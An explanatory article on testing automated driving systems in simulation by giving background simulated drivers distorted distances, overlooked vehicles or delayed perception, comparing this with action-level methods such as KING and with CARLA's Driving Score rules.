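# Testing autonomous driving by altering what other simulated road users perceive

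## How driving systems are tested in simulated traffic

An automated driving system is a set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Developers test these systems in simulation before using them on public roads, because a simulator can repeat a near-collision a thousand times without hurting anyone. The behaviour of the other simulated traffic determines much of what a test can find. Some researchers now introduce errors into what the other simulated drivers perceive. These drivers can misjudge the distance to the car ahead, overlook a vehicle or react to outdated information, and so drive dangerously without being scripted to.

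The *tested system* is the driving system under evaluation; engineers often call its car the ego vehicle. Every other simulated road user is a *background driver*. Each has a *policy*, the function that turns what a driver perceives into a driving action.

### Inside a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of a driving system as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and localization finds the car's position on a map. *Perception* finds and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. *Prediction* forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. *Planning* uses the forecast to pick a safe and comfortable path, and *control* converts that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

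Engineers can debug or replace one module of such a chain at a time, but an error in one module affects the modules after it. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Similarly, if perception places a cyclist at twenty metres who is really at twelve, the planner brakes too late. Inspecting the planner will reveal no fault, because it responded correctly to the scene it received. Tests that make background drivers misperceive their surroundings rely on this same effect.

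An end-to-end system merges the steps into one learned model. Developers train the whole model on the final driving result, so an error in the output leads to adjustments in every layer back to the sensor input. Early versions mapped camera images straight to steering angles, but most current ones do not, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term has become overloaded. Many systems called end-to-end still contain internal maps, lists of objects and forecasts. They count as end-to-end because training adjusts all these parts to improve the final plan. When a unified model fails, finding the component responsible can be harder than in a modular chain, so testers rely more on watching how the car behaves.

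Many systems of both kinds use a *bird's-eye view* (BEV), a top-down map of the road and the objects near the car. A BEV shows a lorry as a rectangle at a certain place in a certain lane, rather than as the patch of pixels it would be in a camera image. Guan and colleagues attribute the format's popularity to its geometry, since lanes, maps and vehicles all appear in a coordinate frame close to the one in which the car plans its motion. A car on a real road has to build its BEV from sensor data and may get it wrong. A background driver in a simulator needs no sensors, because the simulator holds the position of every object and can either draw the map exactly or deliberately introduce errors.

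### Closed-loop simulation

Open-loop testing, the method that requires the fewest resources, compares the path a system plans on a recorded drive with the path the human driver took. It is easy to repeat at scale, but the system's decisions never move the car, so the test cannot show whether the system recovers from its own mistakes.

In *closed-loop simulation* each vehicle's actions change what the others meet next. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, a benchmark for planners, write the cycle as two updates. Let m be the map and x the recent movements of all N vehicles:

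- tested car: next state = C(π(m, x))
- the other N − 1 vehicles: next states = F(m, x)

Here π is the planner under test, C the controller that carries out its plan, and F the model that moves the background traffic. The new states then become part of x, and the cycle repeats ten times per simulated second. Closed-loop testing takes more computation than open-loop testing, and its results depend on F and on how closely the simulator resembles real roads.

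### Three sources of background traffic

*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the misperception framework HDSim. The paper sorts existing background traffic by whether it replays recordings, follows rules or uses learned policies.

Replay moves recorded vehicles along their real paths, but they do not react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind drives into it. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,636 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,000 hours of real driving. The team gave the tested car a feasible path that differed from the recorded one (another turn, a lane change or a different speed) and replayed all other road users. The tested car collided with at least one other vehicle in 83.46% of the scenarios, and in 98.14% the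 time left before a collision fell below half a second at some point. These rates do not describe ordinary replay, because the team selected paths that would interfere with other road users. Still, replay fails when the tested system departs from the recording, which is when a test becomes interesting.

Simulated cars can follow rules that make them react to surrounding traffic, usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and from the gap and speed difference to the vehicle in front. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that popular simulators mostly rely on simple rules of this sort or on replay. They write that the rules capture traffic in aggregate but struggle with the differences between individual drivers. Peng and colleagues measured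 the variety of the vehicles' paths using Shannon entropy, which rises with variety, and got 0.988 for real recordings and 0.841 for IDM cars. No IDM car left the road, and IDM cars kept longer times to collision than real drivers do.

Rule-following cars can still be inconsiderate. An IDM car responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. At one junction, Peng and colleagues saw such a car force its way through as if the tested car were not there. IDM traffic also had a higher rate of collisions with the tested car (2.33%) than their own learned traffic (1.45%).

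Learned policies learn to drive from data. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers collect pairs of a situation and the action a human took in it, then adjust the policy to minimise the average difference between its actions and the human ones. The learned traffic in *nuPlan-R* reached an entropy of 0.987, almost that of the recordings. But such policies copy everyday driving, which contains hardly any crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites SHRP2, a large study of naturalistic driving that recorded thousands of near-crashes but only hundreds of crashes. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) treats this scarcity as a central obstacle to making learned driving safe.

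A learned background driver therefore seldom makes mistakes the way people do. One learned model in the *nuPlan-R* comparison had an off-road rate of 10.18%, against 4.36% in the recordings, but such errors come from the way the network generates motion, so a tester can learn little from them about drowsiness or a missed glance in the mirror. Drivers that take varied paths may also still have similar temperaments. Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) write in *PersonaDrive* that simulators mostly contain agents that behave alike, whether rules or learning produced them.

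### What well-behaved traffic conceals

A system that changes lanes into gaps that are too small can still pass a test if the car behind it is an IDM car. The IDM car receives the exact distance and speed at every step and brakes at once, so there is no collision. If the simulated driver behind instead believes the gap is ten metres longer than it is, the same lane change may end in a crash, so only this second test could reveal the fault. Li and colleagues' main argument for human-like traffic is that idealized surroundings often conceal safety-critical weaknesses.

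Some evidence suggests that the choice of simulated traffic can change which planner scores higher. Peng and colleagues tested the same planners twice on a set of difficult scenarios, first among IDM cars and then among learned ones. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, fell from 75.19 to 67.33 points out of 100, while PlanTF, which learned by imitation, rose from 60.34 to 73.41. The team concludes that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic. That is plausible, but PlanTF and the learned traffic may also suit each other because both learned from human driving.

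More dangerous traffic can also reveal differences between systems that look similar in calm conditions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes nuCrash, a collection of more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios produced by a traffic generator guided by real crash statistics. Five planners differed more clearly in safety in these scenarios than in the ordinary recorded scenes of the nuScenes dataset. Systems must score differently to be ranked, but a wider spread of scores does not prove that the same ranking would hold on the road.

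### CARLA and the Driving Score

Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017). It comes with its own streets, buildings and vehicles, and users choose the sensors and environmental conditions. A server computes the physics and the images. A Python interface on the user's side creates scenarios and controls the agents as the simulation runs (*CARJAN*, 2025).

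CARLA also hosts a public leaderboard. Each tested system drives a set of routes and may request up to eight cameras, two LiDAR units and four radars, but it may not use the simulator's own data about the scene. The routes include dangerous manoeuvres by other road users, each specified in advance. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* lists, among others, a crossing car that runs a red light, a parked car that pulls out and a door that opens into the lane.

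The leaderboard's main result is the *Driving Score*. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines it for each route as

Driving Score = R × P, with P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where R is the percentage of the route that the system completed, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The overall score is the mean over all routes. Take a system that completes its route and hits one other vehicle on the way. R is 100, the coefficient for a vehicle collision is 0.70, and the score is 100 / 1.70, or about 58.8. A second such collision would bring it down to 100 / 2.40, about 41.7.

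The table lists the current coefficients. It also shows the score for a complete route with a single infraction under both the current and previous versions.

| Infraction | Coefficient (2.1) | Score with one infraction (2.1) | Same drive under 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.70 | 58.8 | 60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.60 | 62.5 | 65 |
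| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71.4 | 70 |
| Failure to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 71.4 | 70 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.40 | 71.4 | 70 |
| Driving too slowly for the traffic | up to 0.40 | 71.4 or more | 70 or more |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80.0 | 80 |

Driving off the road has no coefficient of its own; that stretch of the route simply earns nothing.

Version 2.1 has been current since March 2025. The two columns hardly differ with one infraction but diverge with several, because CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the penalties together, as version 1.0 had done. Under that rule, a system that hit another vehicle once in every quarter of a route had 50 × 0.6², or 18 points, at the halfway mark and only 100 × 0.6⁴, about 13, at the end, so it scored higher by stopping halfway. According to CARLA's organisers, participants noticed this and began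 to look for the best moment to give up. Under the new formula, the same system has 20.8 points at halfway and 26.3 at the end, so it scores higher by continuing. The organisers advise against comparing scores from 2.0 and 2.1. Other benchmarks also report a Driving Score, including Bench2Drive, a common closed-loop test for end-to-end systems, so a score means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

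The published rules in both versions do not exempt collisions that the other driver caused. This matters little when the surrounding traffic drives safely, but it matters more when the background drivers are dangerous by design, as they are in HDSim.

A simulation can introduce perception errors into the tested system itself. For instance, a perception error model adds realistic detection errors to the true scene before it reaches the system's planner. HDSim instead introduces errors into what some of the surrounding drivers perceive, while the tested system perceives the simulated world accurately.

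## Changing what a driver perceives instead of what it does

Suppose a background driver is following another car at 20 m/s, and a tester wants it to follow dangerously closely. The tester can leave the driver's policy alone and feed it a gap that is too long. Alternatively, the tester can let the policy choose how hard to brake and then halve the braking, or can train a new policy that keeps short gaps. Write o for the driver's observation of the true scene and π for its policy, so that the driver normally takes the action π(o). The interventions are then:

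- perception-level perturbation: π(f(o)), where f falsifies the observation
- action-level perturbation: g(π(o)), where g alters the action that the policy chose
- retraining: π′(o), where π′ is a different policy

The simulator always works with the true scene. If the car ahead is 30 m away and f changes this to 42 m, the driver brakes as if the car were 42 m away, but a collision happens when the true gap reaches zero.

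*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on learned policies, includes a driving example of an altered action. A vehicle decides to steer at an angle α, and a perturbation changes this to α + ε before the wheels turn. Nothing in the vehicle's view of the road accounts for the extra ε. When the observation is falsified instead, the policy always chooses the steering angle itself, but for a scene that does not exist. Li, Wu and colleagues justify their design by the same contrast between a falsified input and a modified driving model in *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests*, the conference version of the HDSim paper.

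### The state-adversarial decision process

The formalism behind π(f(o)) comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

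Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary that tampers with what the policy observes. Their *state-adversarial Markov decision process* is the 6-tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). The new element B(s) is the set of states that the adversary may pass off as s. The adversary is a function ν that picks a substitute ν(s) from B(s), and each step then runs as follows:

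- action: a is drawn from π(· | ν(s))
- next state: s′ is drawn from p(· | s, a)

The second line contains s, not ν(s), because the environment transitions from its true state regardless of what the policy observed. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and may crash into a wall.

Without B, the adversary could show the policy any state, and the problem would become trivial. Zhang and colleagues intend B(s) to contain states close to the true one, such as those within a sensor's margin of error. For a background driver, B(s) would contain scenes that a person might plausibly mistake for the real one. These could include a scene with a gap that is wrong by 40%, or the same street with one motorcycle missing.

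The definition needs some adjustment to fit traffic testing. Zhang and colleagues study attacks on the system they want to make robust, and their adversary looks for the false observation that most reduces that system's reward. In a traffic test, another road user receives the false observations, and the tested system is part of that road user's environment. The tester also wants errors that people make, which are seldom the worst possible ones.

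The formal analysis also assumes that ν depends only on the current state and never changes. A driver who reacts to the scene of one second ago violates the first condition, and a driver who gradually tires violates the second. Zhang and colleagues leave such adversaries to future work. Their process therefore covers a misjudged distance exactly, but it covers outdated information only if the state includes the recent past.

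One of their theorems helps predict when a misperception will matter. The policy's loss of expected reward under the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest difference between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), where ŝ is any state in B(s). A misperception therefore has little effect if the policy would do nearly the same thing in both scenes. For example, a driver who misjudges the distance to a car 300 metres ahead goes on driving as before. The theorem is of little use as a numerical limit, since with a discount factor of 0.99 the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward available in a single step.

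A slippery road does not fit this model because it changes how the car moves, while the driver's observations remain accurate. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up paper, assigns such cases to the robust Markov decision process, which varies the transition probabilities p, and warns against confusing the two models.

### The argument for falsifying perception

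Li and colleagues claim two advantages for falsifying the driving model's input: the original model keeps working correctly, and a human inspector can explain the resulting accidents.

1. The policy drives competently when its observations are true.
2. It would also drive competently in the false scene f(o), if that scene were real.
3. So each action makes sense for the scene that the driver perceives.
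4. The false scenes follow one another as real scenes do, so the actions add up to a coherent drive.
5. The tester can compare the true scene with the false one at any moment, and so can explain why the driver acted as it did.

The tester can easily check the first premise by letting the policy drive without any falsification. HDSim's misperceiving drivers also completed every route in ordinary traffic, although their Driving Scores fell by 3.2 to 12.6 points from 91.2. This is some evidence for the first four steps together, but it is coarse, because a driver can finish a route while doing several things that no person would do.

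Premise 2 looks the weakest, because a learned policy is trained on only a limited range of scenes. A gap shown at 1.4 times its true length falls well inside that range, but a BEV in which two cars overlap or a lorry has shrunk to the size of a bicycle may fall outside it. The policy's response may then suit neither the true scene nor the false one.

If a background driver swerves strangely on a falsified map, its network may be handling odd inputs poorly, in which case the tester learns nothing about tired or drunk people. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) found that a planner with a similar policy handled unusual traffic poorly even when it received an exact bird's-eye-view (BEV) map. It collided on 17.48% of routes through busy junctions with hand-written scenarios, but in 82.5% of scenarios in which an algorithm had adjusted the other cars' movements to cause a collision.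 The team calls such planners "surprisingly brittle", though the second figure overstates the weakness because some of those collisions were unavoidable.

The fourth premise requires f to keep the error constant or change it slowly. Suppose the car ahead appears at 42 metres, then 31, then 45, within three steps of the simulation. Each gap is possible by itself, but the car seems to leap back and forth, and a policy that estimates speed from successive positions will brake and accelerate wildly.

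Step 5 is true by construction, because the tester wrote f, but it explains only the simulated accident. Real drivers who behave this way may not have the same misperception, and the worked example below suggests that their behaviour may not be enough to show whether they do.

If every action is one that the policy would take in some scene, then this method cannot produce actions outside the policy's repertoire. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a paper on attacks in reinforcement learning, formally defines this repertoire as the set of all policies that an adversary can produce from π through permitted falsifications. A policy that learned to avoid collisions may hit a car that it has overlooked, but it will not ram a car that it perceives correctly or chase the tested car when that car swerves away. Testing against road rage would therefore require another method.

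Even this limit holds only while the misperceptions stay plausible. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) describes a network that slightly altered the pixels reaching a trained game-playing agent. The agent's policy stayed the same, but the agent began to pursue the attackers' goal of hitting the centre fifth of its opponent's score line. A tester could perhaps lure a background driver into the tested car in the same way, by always showing the driver a free lane where that car is. The restriction to human-like errors therefore rules out deliberate ramming, which the form π(f(o)) alone does not.

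### A misjudged gap in the intelligent driver model

The Intelligent Driver Model, the standard rule for simulated cars, is simple enough to show what a misperception does. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, give a car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, the time gap T and the minimum gap s₀ describe the driving style, and s* is the gap the driver wants. If s is much larger than s*, the car accelerates towards v₀. If s is too small, the last term makes the car brake. In critical situations it brakes harder than strictly necessary, which makes the model free of collisions.

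When both cars travel at the same constant speed, Δv and the acceleration are zero. Solving for s gives the steady gap:

s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

If a driver travels at 20 m/s with a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 s and a minimum gap of 2 m, the numerator is 2 + 1.5 × 20 = 32 m and the root is about 0.896. The driver therefore settles 35.7 m behind the car ahead.

If the driver perceives every gap as 1.4 times its true size, the policy still settles where the gap appears to be 35.7 m, so the true gap is 35.7 / 1.4, or about 25.5 m. At that distance, the misperceiving driver holds its speed, while an accurate driver would brake at 0.77a (0.77 m/s² if a is 1 m/s²).

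The example falsifies only the gap, so the driver still perceives its own speed correctly. Traffic researchers also make this assumption about speed when they model human error. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) adds errors to the gap and the speed difference, but treats a driver's own speed as known because the driver can read it from the dashboard. In steady driving the speed difference is zero, so multiplying it by an error would not change the result here. Adding an error to it would change the result, because a driver who wrongly believes that the gap is closing wants a larger gap and settles further back.

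The same tailgating can arise without misperception. In the formula, the false gap turns the braking term into (s*/(1.4s))², which equals ((s*/1.4)/s)². A driver who sees gaps as 1.4 times their true length therefore behaves exactly like one who sees gaps correctly but wants only 71% of the normal gap. This second driver would have a time gap of 1.07 s instead of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 1.43 m instead of 2 m, and a comfortable braking rate 1.96 times as high.

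This identity holds at every speed and distance, so the two drivers follow the same trajectory in any traffic. A recording therefore cannot show whether a tailgater misjudges distances or is willing to follow closely.

Task difficulty is another possible explanation. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (Kashifi, 2025) describes earlier work by Saifuzzaman and colleagues, who multiply the desired gap or the acceleration by a factor for the current difficulty of the driving task. A factor of 0.71 on the desired gap would again produce the same trajectory. Kashifi objects that such a factor only rescales the behaviour and leaves out how people adapt. A driver on the phone, for example, may slow down or leave more room to compensate. The same objection applies to a fixed misperception, because the policy π receives no sign that its observations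 are poor and so does not compensate by driving more carefully.

Patterns of congestion do not reveal the cause either. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing added reaction times and estimation errors to existing car-following models in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*. These made traffic less stable, but the effect largely disappeared once the simulated drivers also looked several vehicles ahead and anticipated what would happen. Traffic then had the same qualitative dynamics as in the original model, which assumed perfect drivers.

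The cause of the tailgating may not matter to a tester, since the tested system meets the same car at the same distance either way. If the cause doesn't matter, reducing T and s₀ and increasing b would more simply achieve everything the misperception does.

Two kinds of misperception that produce similar gaps at cruising speed can make very different tests. If the driver adds ten metres to every gap instead of multiplying it by 1.4, its steady gap at 20 m/s is 25.7 m, nearly the same as before. When the traffic stops, the driver with the factor of 1.4 comes to rest 1.43 m behind the car ahead. Because it is equivalent to an accurate driver with other parameters, it remains collision-free, as in the original model, provided its brakes are good enough for the harder braking it needs. The driver with the ten extra metres aims to stop where the gap appears to be 2 m, but that point is 8 m beyond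 the other car's rear bumper, so it crashes.

### A car that the driver has not seen

A driver may also fail to notice one particular car. *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024), which concerns systems that assist human drivers, distinguishes this *notice error* from misjudging another vehicle's speed. In its model, the driver is either aware of an object or not.

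In the Intelligent Driver Model, a notice error removes the car that the driver fails to notice from the formula. The gap s becomes the distance to the next vehicle beyond that car, or infinity if the road beyond is empty. When the gap is infinite, the braking term is zero, and a driver at 20 m/s accelerates towards the unseen car at about 0.80a.

Suppose the tested car has just pulled into this driver's lane, detects that the driver is not slowing down, and speeds up to reopen the gap. A tailgater with a reduced s* responds, because the manoeuvre changes both the gap and the closing speed. A driver who has not seen the tested car does not respond, but still stops at a red light and brakes for a van that moves in from the other side. No rescaling of s* can reproduce this combination. Setting s* to zero would make the driver ignore the van as well as the tested car.

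Any behaviour produced by π(f(o)) could also be produced by changing the policy, for example by writing one that ignores exactly one car. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed policy and a fixed adversary can always be "merged" into a single policy, so in principle every misperceiving driver is also an accurate driver with some other policy. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* extends this to attacks on actions, which are also equivalent to replacing π with another policy. The advantage of altering perception is practical. A tester can delete one car from a driver's observation for two seconds with a short instruction, whereas the same lapse is awkward to express as a change to following distance or steering.

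### KING and the direct control of actions

KING, a method by Hanselmann and colleagues, uses action-level perturbation to cause collisions. It starts with harmless traffic in the CARLA simulator, where a rule-based expert drives one, two or four background cars along routes close to that of the tested car. Like the earlier AdvSim method, KING then adjusts the steering and throttle of every background car at every time step. A scenario lasts 20 seconds, or 80 steps, so four cars give 640 numbers to adjust.

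KING scores each run with an objective function. The score falls as the nearest background car gets closer to the tested car, and rises when background cars come too close to one another or to the edge of the road. To lower the score, KING uses the kinematic bicycle model, a simplified model of how a car moves, to compute how a small change in each steering or throttle value would shift the cars' later positions. It slightly changes all these values in the direction that lowers the score, reruns the simulation with the tested system reacting, and repeats this until a collision occurs or the computing time runs out.

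With 180 seconds of computing per route, KING produced a collision in 82.5% of 240 scenarios. The best alternative, which tried variations without computing gradients, reached 68.3%. KING's gradients leave out how the tested system would react to each change. Including these reactions lowered the rate to 75.8%, because each round of the search took longer. In about a fifth of the scenarios with four background cars, even the rule-based expert found no safe way through, so not every collision points to a fault in the tested system.

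A background car under KING has no misperception for a tester to inspect. It turns across the tested car's path because this lowers the search's cost function, and a real driver might have no reason to do the same. Its trajectory is also fixed once the search ends. Hanselmann and colleagues trained the planner further and tested it on held-out scenarios, all of which had previously ended in a collision. Further training on ordinary traffic alone cut the collision rate to 57.14%. The team suggests that a slightly different driving style can be enough to solve a scenario whose other cars follow fixed paths. Adding dangerous scenarios to the training cut the rate to 28.57%, so those scenarios accounted for part of the improvement. A misperceiving driver keeps responding to whatever it perceives, so the tested car cannot avoid it merely by arriving a second later.

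KING is more efficient because it searches for collisions, whereas a driver who misjudges distances may travel for hours without endangering the tested car.

Action-level perturbation can give a background vehicle either a set path or a policy that adapts to the tested car. *RCG* (2025), which generates dangerous scenarios for training, allows both because it defines a perturbation as any change to a background vehicle's behaviour. Keeping the altered behaviour fair is harder. *SaFeR* (2026) modifies the motion of one critical vehicle under limits meant to ensure that the tested car can still avoid a collision. In its comparison, ADV-BMT had the highest collision rate, but no driver could have avoided most of those collisions.

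Testers can also leave perception and action unchanged. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep every driving policy fixed and search only for where one additional vehicle should start and where it should be heading.

### What "without retraining" means

Li and colleagues present HDSim as a method that needs no retraining. It does leave the tested system unchanged, but so does almost every black-box test, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs and not its internal workings. KING leaves the tested planner unchanged during its search, and the further training came afterwards as a remedy. Wu and colleagues do not change the tested system either, although they train their scene generator anew for each combination of driving policies.

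Falsifying a driver's input removes the need to train a new background policy for each driving style. Wu and colleagues, for example, used three drivers trained by reinforcement learning with different penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The penalty weights were 0.1 for the aggressive driver, 0.5 for the normal one and 3.0 for the cautious one. On recorded traffic scenes, these drivers collided in 4.4%, 0.5% and 0.0% of cases, respectively.

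Each additional style of this kind needs another round of training, and it is unclear which penalty weight would produce a driver who fails to check a mirror. Perception-level perturbation uses one policy for all styles, and the tester writes a different perturbation f for each.

A tester still has to obtain a base policy, design each f, and check that the policy responds to it sensibly. Altering perception saves no training for a rule-based driver, because a tester can change T from 1.5 to 1.07 seconds in one line of code. The saving is therefore largest when the background driver is learned and the error, such as overlooking a car, cannot be expressed by any parameter of its driving style.

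## The kinds of misperception given to simulated drivers

Researchers have mostly given simulated drivers four kinds of misperception, which create risk in different ways.

| Kind of misperception | Source of the risk | Crashes it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted magnitude | A wrong estimate of distance or speed | Rear-end; side impact after pulling into too small a gap |
| Inattention | A missing object | Any collision with the overlooked vehicle, often without braking |
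| Delay | Late knowledge | Rear-end when traffic ahead slows; head-on where the road bends |
| Occlusion | A missing object, then late knowledge once it comes into view | Head-on and angle collisions at junctions |

The crash types for occlusion come from a count of simulated collisions. The others are mostly inferences from how the vehicles move.

Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator, offers similar options. According to PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter driver error*, a simulated driver can temporarily stop reacting to the vehicles ahead, misjudge the speed of other vehicles, or drift sideways while distracted. The sideways drift is closer to a change in the driver's actions than in its perception.

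### Distorted distances and speeds

Treiber and colleagues define the errors of their human driver model in two equations. If s is the true gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing, the driver reacts to

- perceived gap = s · exp(0.05 w₁)
- perceived closing speed = Δv + 0.01 s · w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are independent random quantities with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, s is in metres and speeds are in metres per second. When w₁ and w₂ both equal one, a 30 m gap looks like 31.5 m and the closing speed is wrong by 0.3 m/s. At 100 m the errors are about 5 m and 1 m/s. The speed error grows with distance because people in experiments estimated the time left before a collision with roughly constant uncertainty.

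Both random quantities change slowly. At each time step Δt the simulation computes

w(t + Δt) = e^(−Δt/τ) · w(t) + √(2Δt/τ) · η

where η is a new draw from the normal distribution and τ is 20 seconds. A driver who overestimates the gap now will therefore probably still overestimate it a few seconds later. A very long τ would give each driver a permanent bias, such as always seeing gaps as 1.4 times their true length.

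Errors of this size hardly make a driver dangerous. An Intelligent Driver Model car travelling at 20 m/s normally settles 35.7 m behind the car ahead. If w₁ stays at one, it settles at 34.0 m. If w₂ stays at minus one, so that the car ahead seems to be pulling away, it settles at about 32.7 m (with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s², the values that Treiber and colleagues use). A gap that looks 1.4 times its true length would lie almost seven standard deviations from the mean. The model was meant to explain traffic jams, and the exact form of the errors mattered little for that purpose. When Treiber and colleagues replaced them with random changes to the acceleration, the traffic behaved essentially as before.

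SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, lets users equip individual vehicles with an imperfect driver. As SUMO's *Driver State* explains, errors can arise at many stages of driving, but the software adds them only at the perception stage. With the default coefficients, the equations are

- perceived gap = s + 0.75 s · e
- perceived speed difference = true difference + 0.15 s · e

The error e again varies slowly and at random. Its size depends on a noise intensity of 0.2 × (1 − awareness), where the driver's awareness is a number between 0.1 and 1. Less aware drivers make larger errors, which also change faster. The default awareness is 1, which produces no errors, so a user who only switches the feature on will notice no difference.

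Both SUMO equations contain the same e. According to a reply in *Perception errors*, a thread on SUMO's user mailing list, by default a driver who overestimates the gap also overestimates the speed of the car ahead. If e is 0.1, a 40 m gap looks like 43 m and the car ahead seems 0.6 m/s faster than it is. Both errors encourage the driver to move closer, whereas the two independent errors in the human driver model can cancel out. According to the same reply, e has no upper or lower limit. Below about −1.33, SUMO's formula would give a negative gap, which cannot happen in Treiber and colleagues' equation because it uses an exponential.

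In both models the average error is zero, so the driver keeps too much distance about as often as too little. A tester who wants a consistently dangerous driver has to add a bias.

Van Lint, Calvert and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the effects of perception errors and anticipation strategies on traffic accidents*, tested whether unbiased perception errors cause crashes. They simulated nine kilometres of motorway with a merge and a lane drop, using driving rules that produce no collisions when perception is perfect. They then varied the standard deviation of the distance error from 0 to 10% and the minimum reaction time from 0 to 0.5 seconds. They found some evidence that driving stays safe despite these errors if reaction times are short and drivers anticipate in a simple way, for instance by assuming that other cars hold their speed. With longer reaction times, drivers needed more advanced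 anticipation. The team ran each combination only three times, so they could easily have missed rare crashes. Still, moderate misjudgements seem to reduce the safety margin without eliminating it, and a crash usually requires something else to go wrong as well.

A distortion can also make a driver safer. *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues, 2022) presents HMIway-env, a simulator built to train an in-car system that warns distracted drivers. The simulator makes a driver cautious by enlarging the surrounding vehicles in the driver's observation, so that they appear closer. The enlargement factor is 9 for cautious drivers and 3 for confident ones.

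If a vehicle grows equally in all directions, a car 5 m long becomes 15 m long at a factor of 3, and its rear bumper appears 5 m closer. At a factor of 9, the bumper appears 20 m closer. Enlargement subtracts a fixed distance from each perceived gap rather than multiplying it, so the cautious driver stops far behind the car ahead. Shrinking the vehicles would add a fixed distance to each perceived gap, which can cause a crash when traffic stops. But DeCastro and colleagues trained their driver policy with the different driver types already in place, so their simulator does not show how a policy that has already been trained responds when vehicles are enlarged.

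An overestimated gap mainly leads to rear-end collisions. At a junction or during a lane change, a driver who underestimates the speed of an approaching car may pull out in front of it, and is then more likely to be hit from the side or behind.

### Vehicles the driver overlooks

The clearest demonstration of a driver overlooking vehicles is an experiment by Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They took a policy that reinforcement learning had already trained in GPUDrive, a driving simulator, and had it drive through a recorded motorway scene. Between conditions they changed only which other vehicles the policy received, with 40 trials in each condition:

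- With every vehicle in its observation, the agent drove around a slower vehicle ahead and continued to its goal.
- With only that slower vehicle in its observation, it drove in much the same way.
- With only an irrelevant vehicle behind it, it headed straight for the goal and crashed.

The paper plots the 40 paths in each condition but gives no crash rate. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not swerve or brake in response, so a tested system in their place might have avoided the collision.

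The agent drove nearly as well with one relevant vehicle as with all of them. Deleting vehicles at random will therefore often change nothing, and a tester needs some rule for choosing what the driver overlooks. Banerjee and colleagues take theirs from a psychological theory in which people attend only to what their plan requires. Let C be the set of objects that the driver notices. The driver picks C with a probability proportional to

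exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the reward the driver would actually earn by planning with only the objects in C. The number of objects, |C|, represents mental effort, and H(C) represents the driver's habits, such as paying little attention to ice after years in a warm climate. In a small grid world, a driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crossed one patch but avoided the next. A driver with a strong habit crossed both and risked sliding into parked cars.

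This rule makes dangerous oversights rare unless the driver's habits make them more likely, which seems realistic. But computing V(C) requires knowing what would happen if each object were overlooked, and the driver cannot know this about a car that he or she has not noticed. The formula is therefore better read as describing which oversights are likely than as explaining how they happen. The driver also chooses C only once, at the start of the drive, so an overlooked car stays overlooked. Banerjee and colleagues leave attention that changes during the drive to future work.

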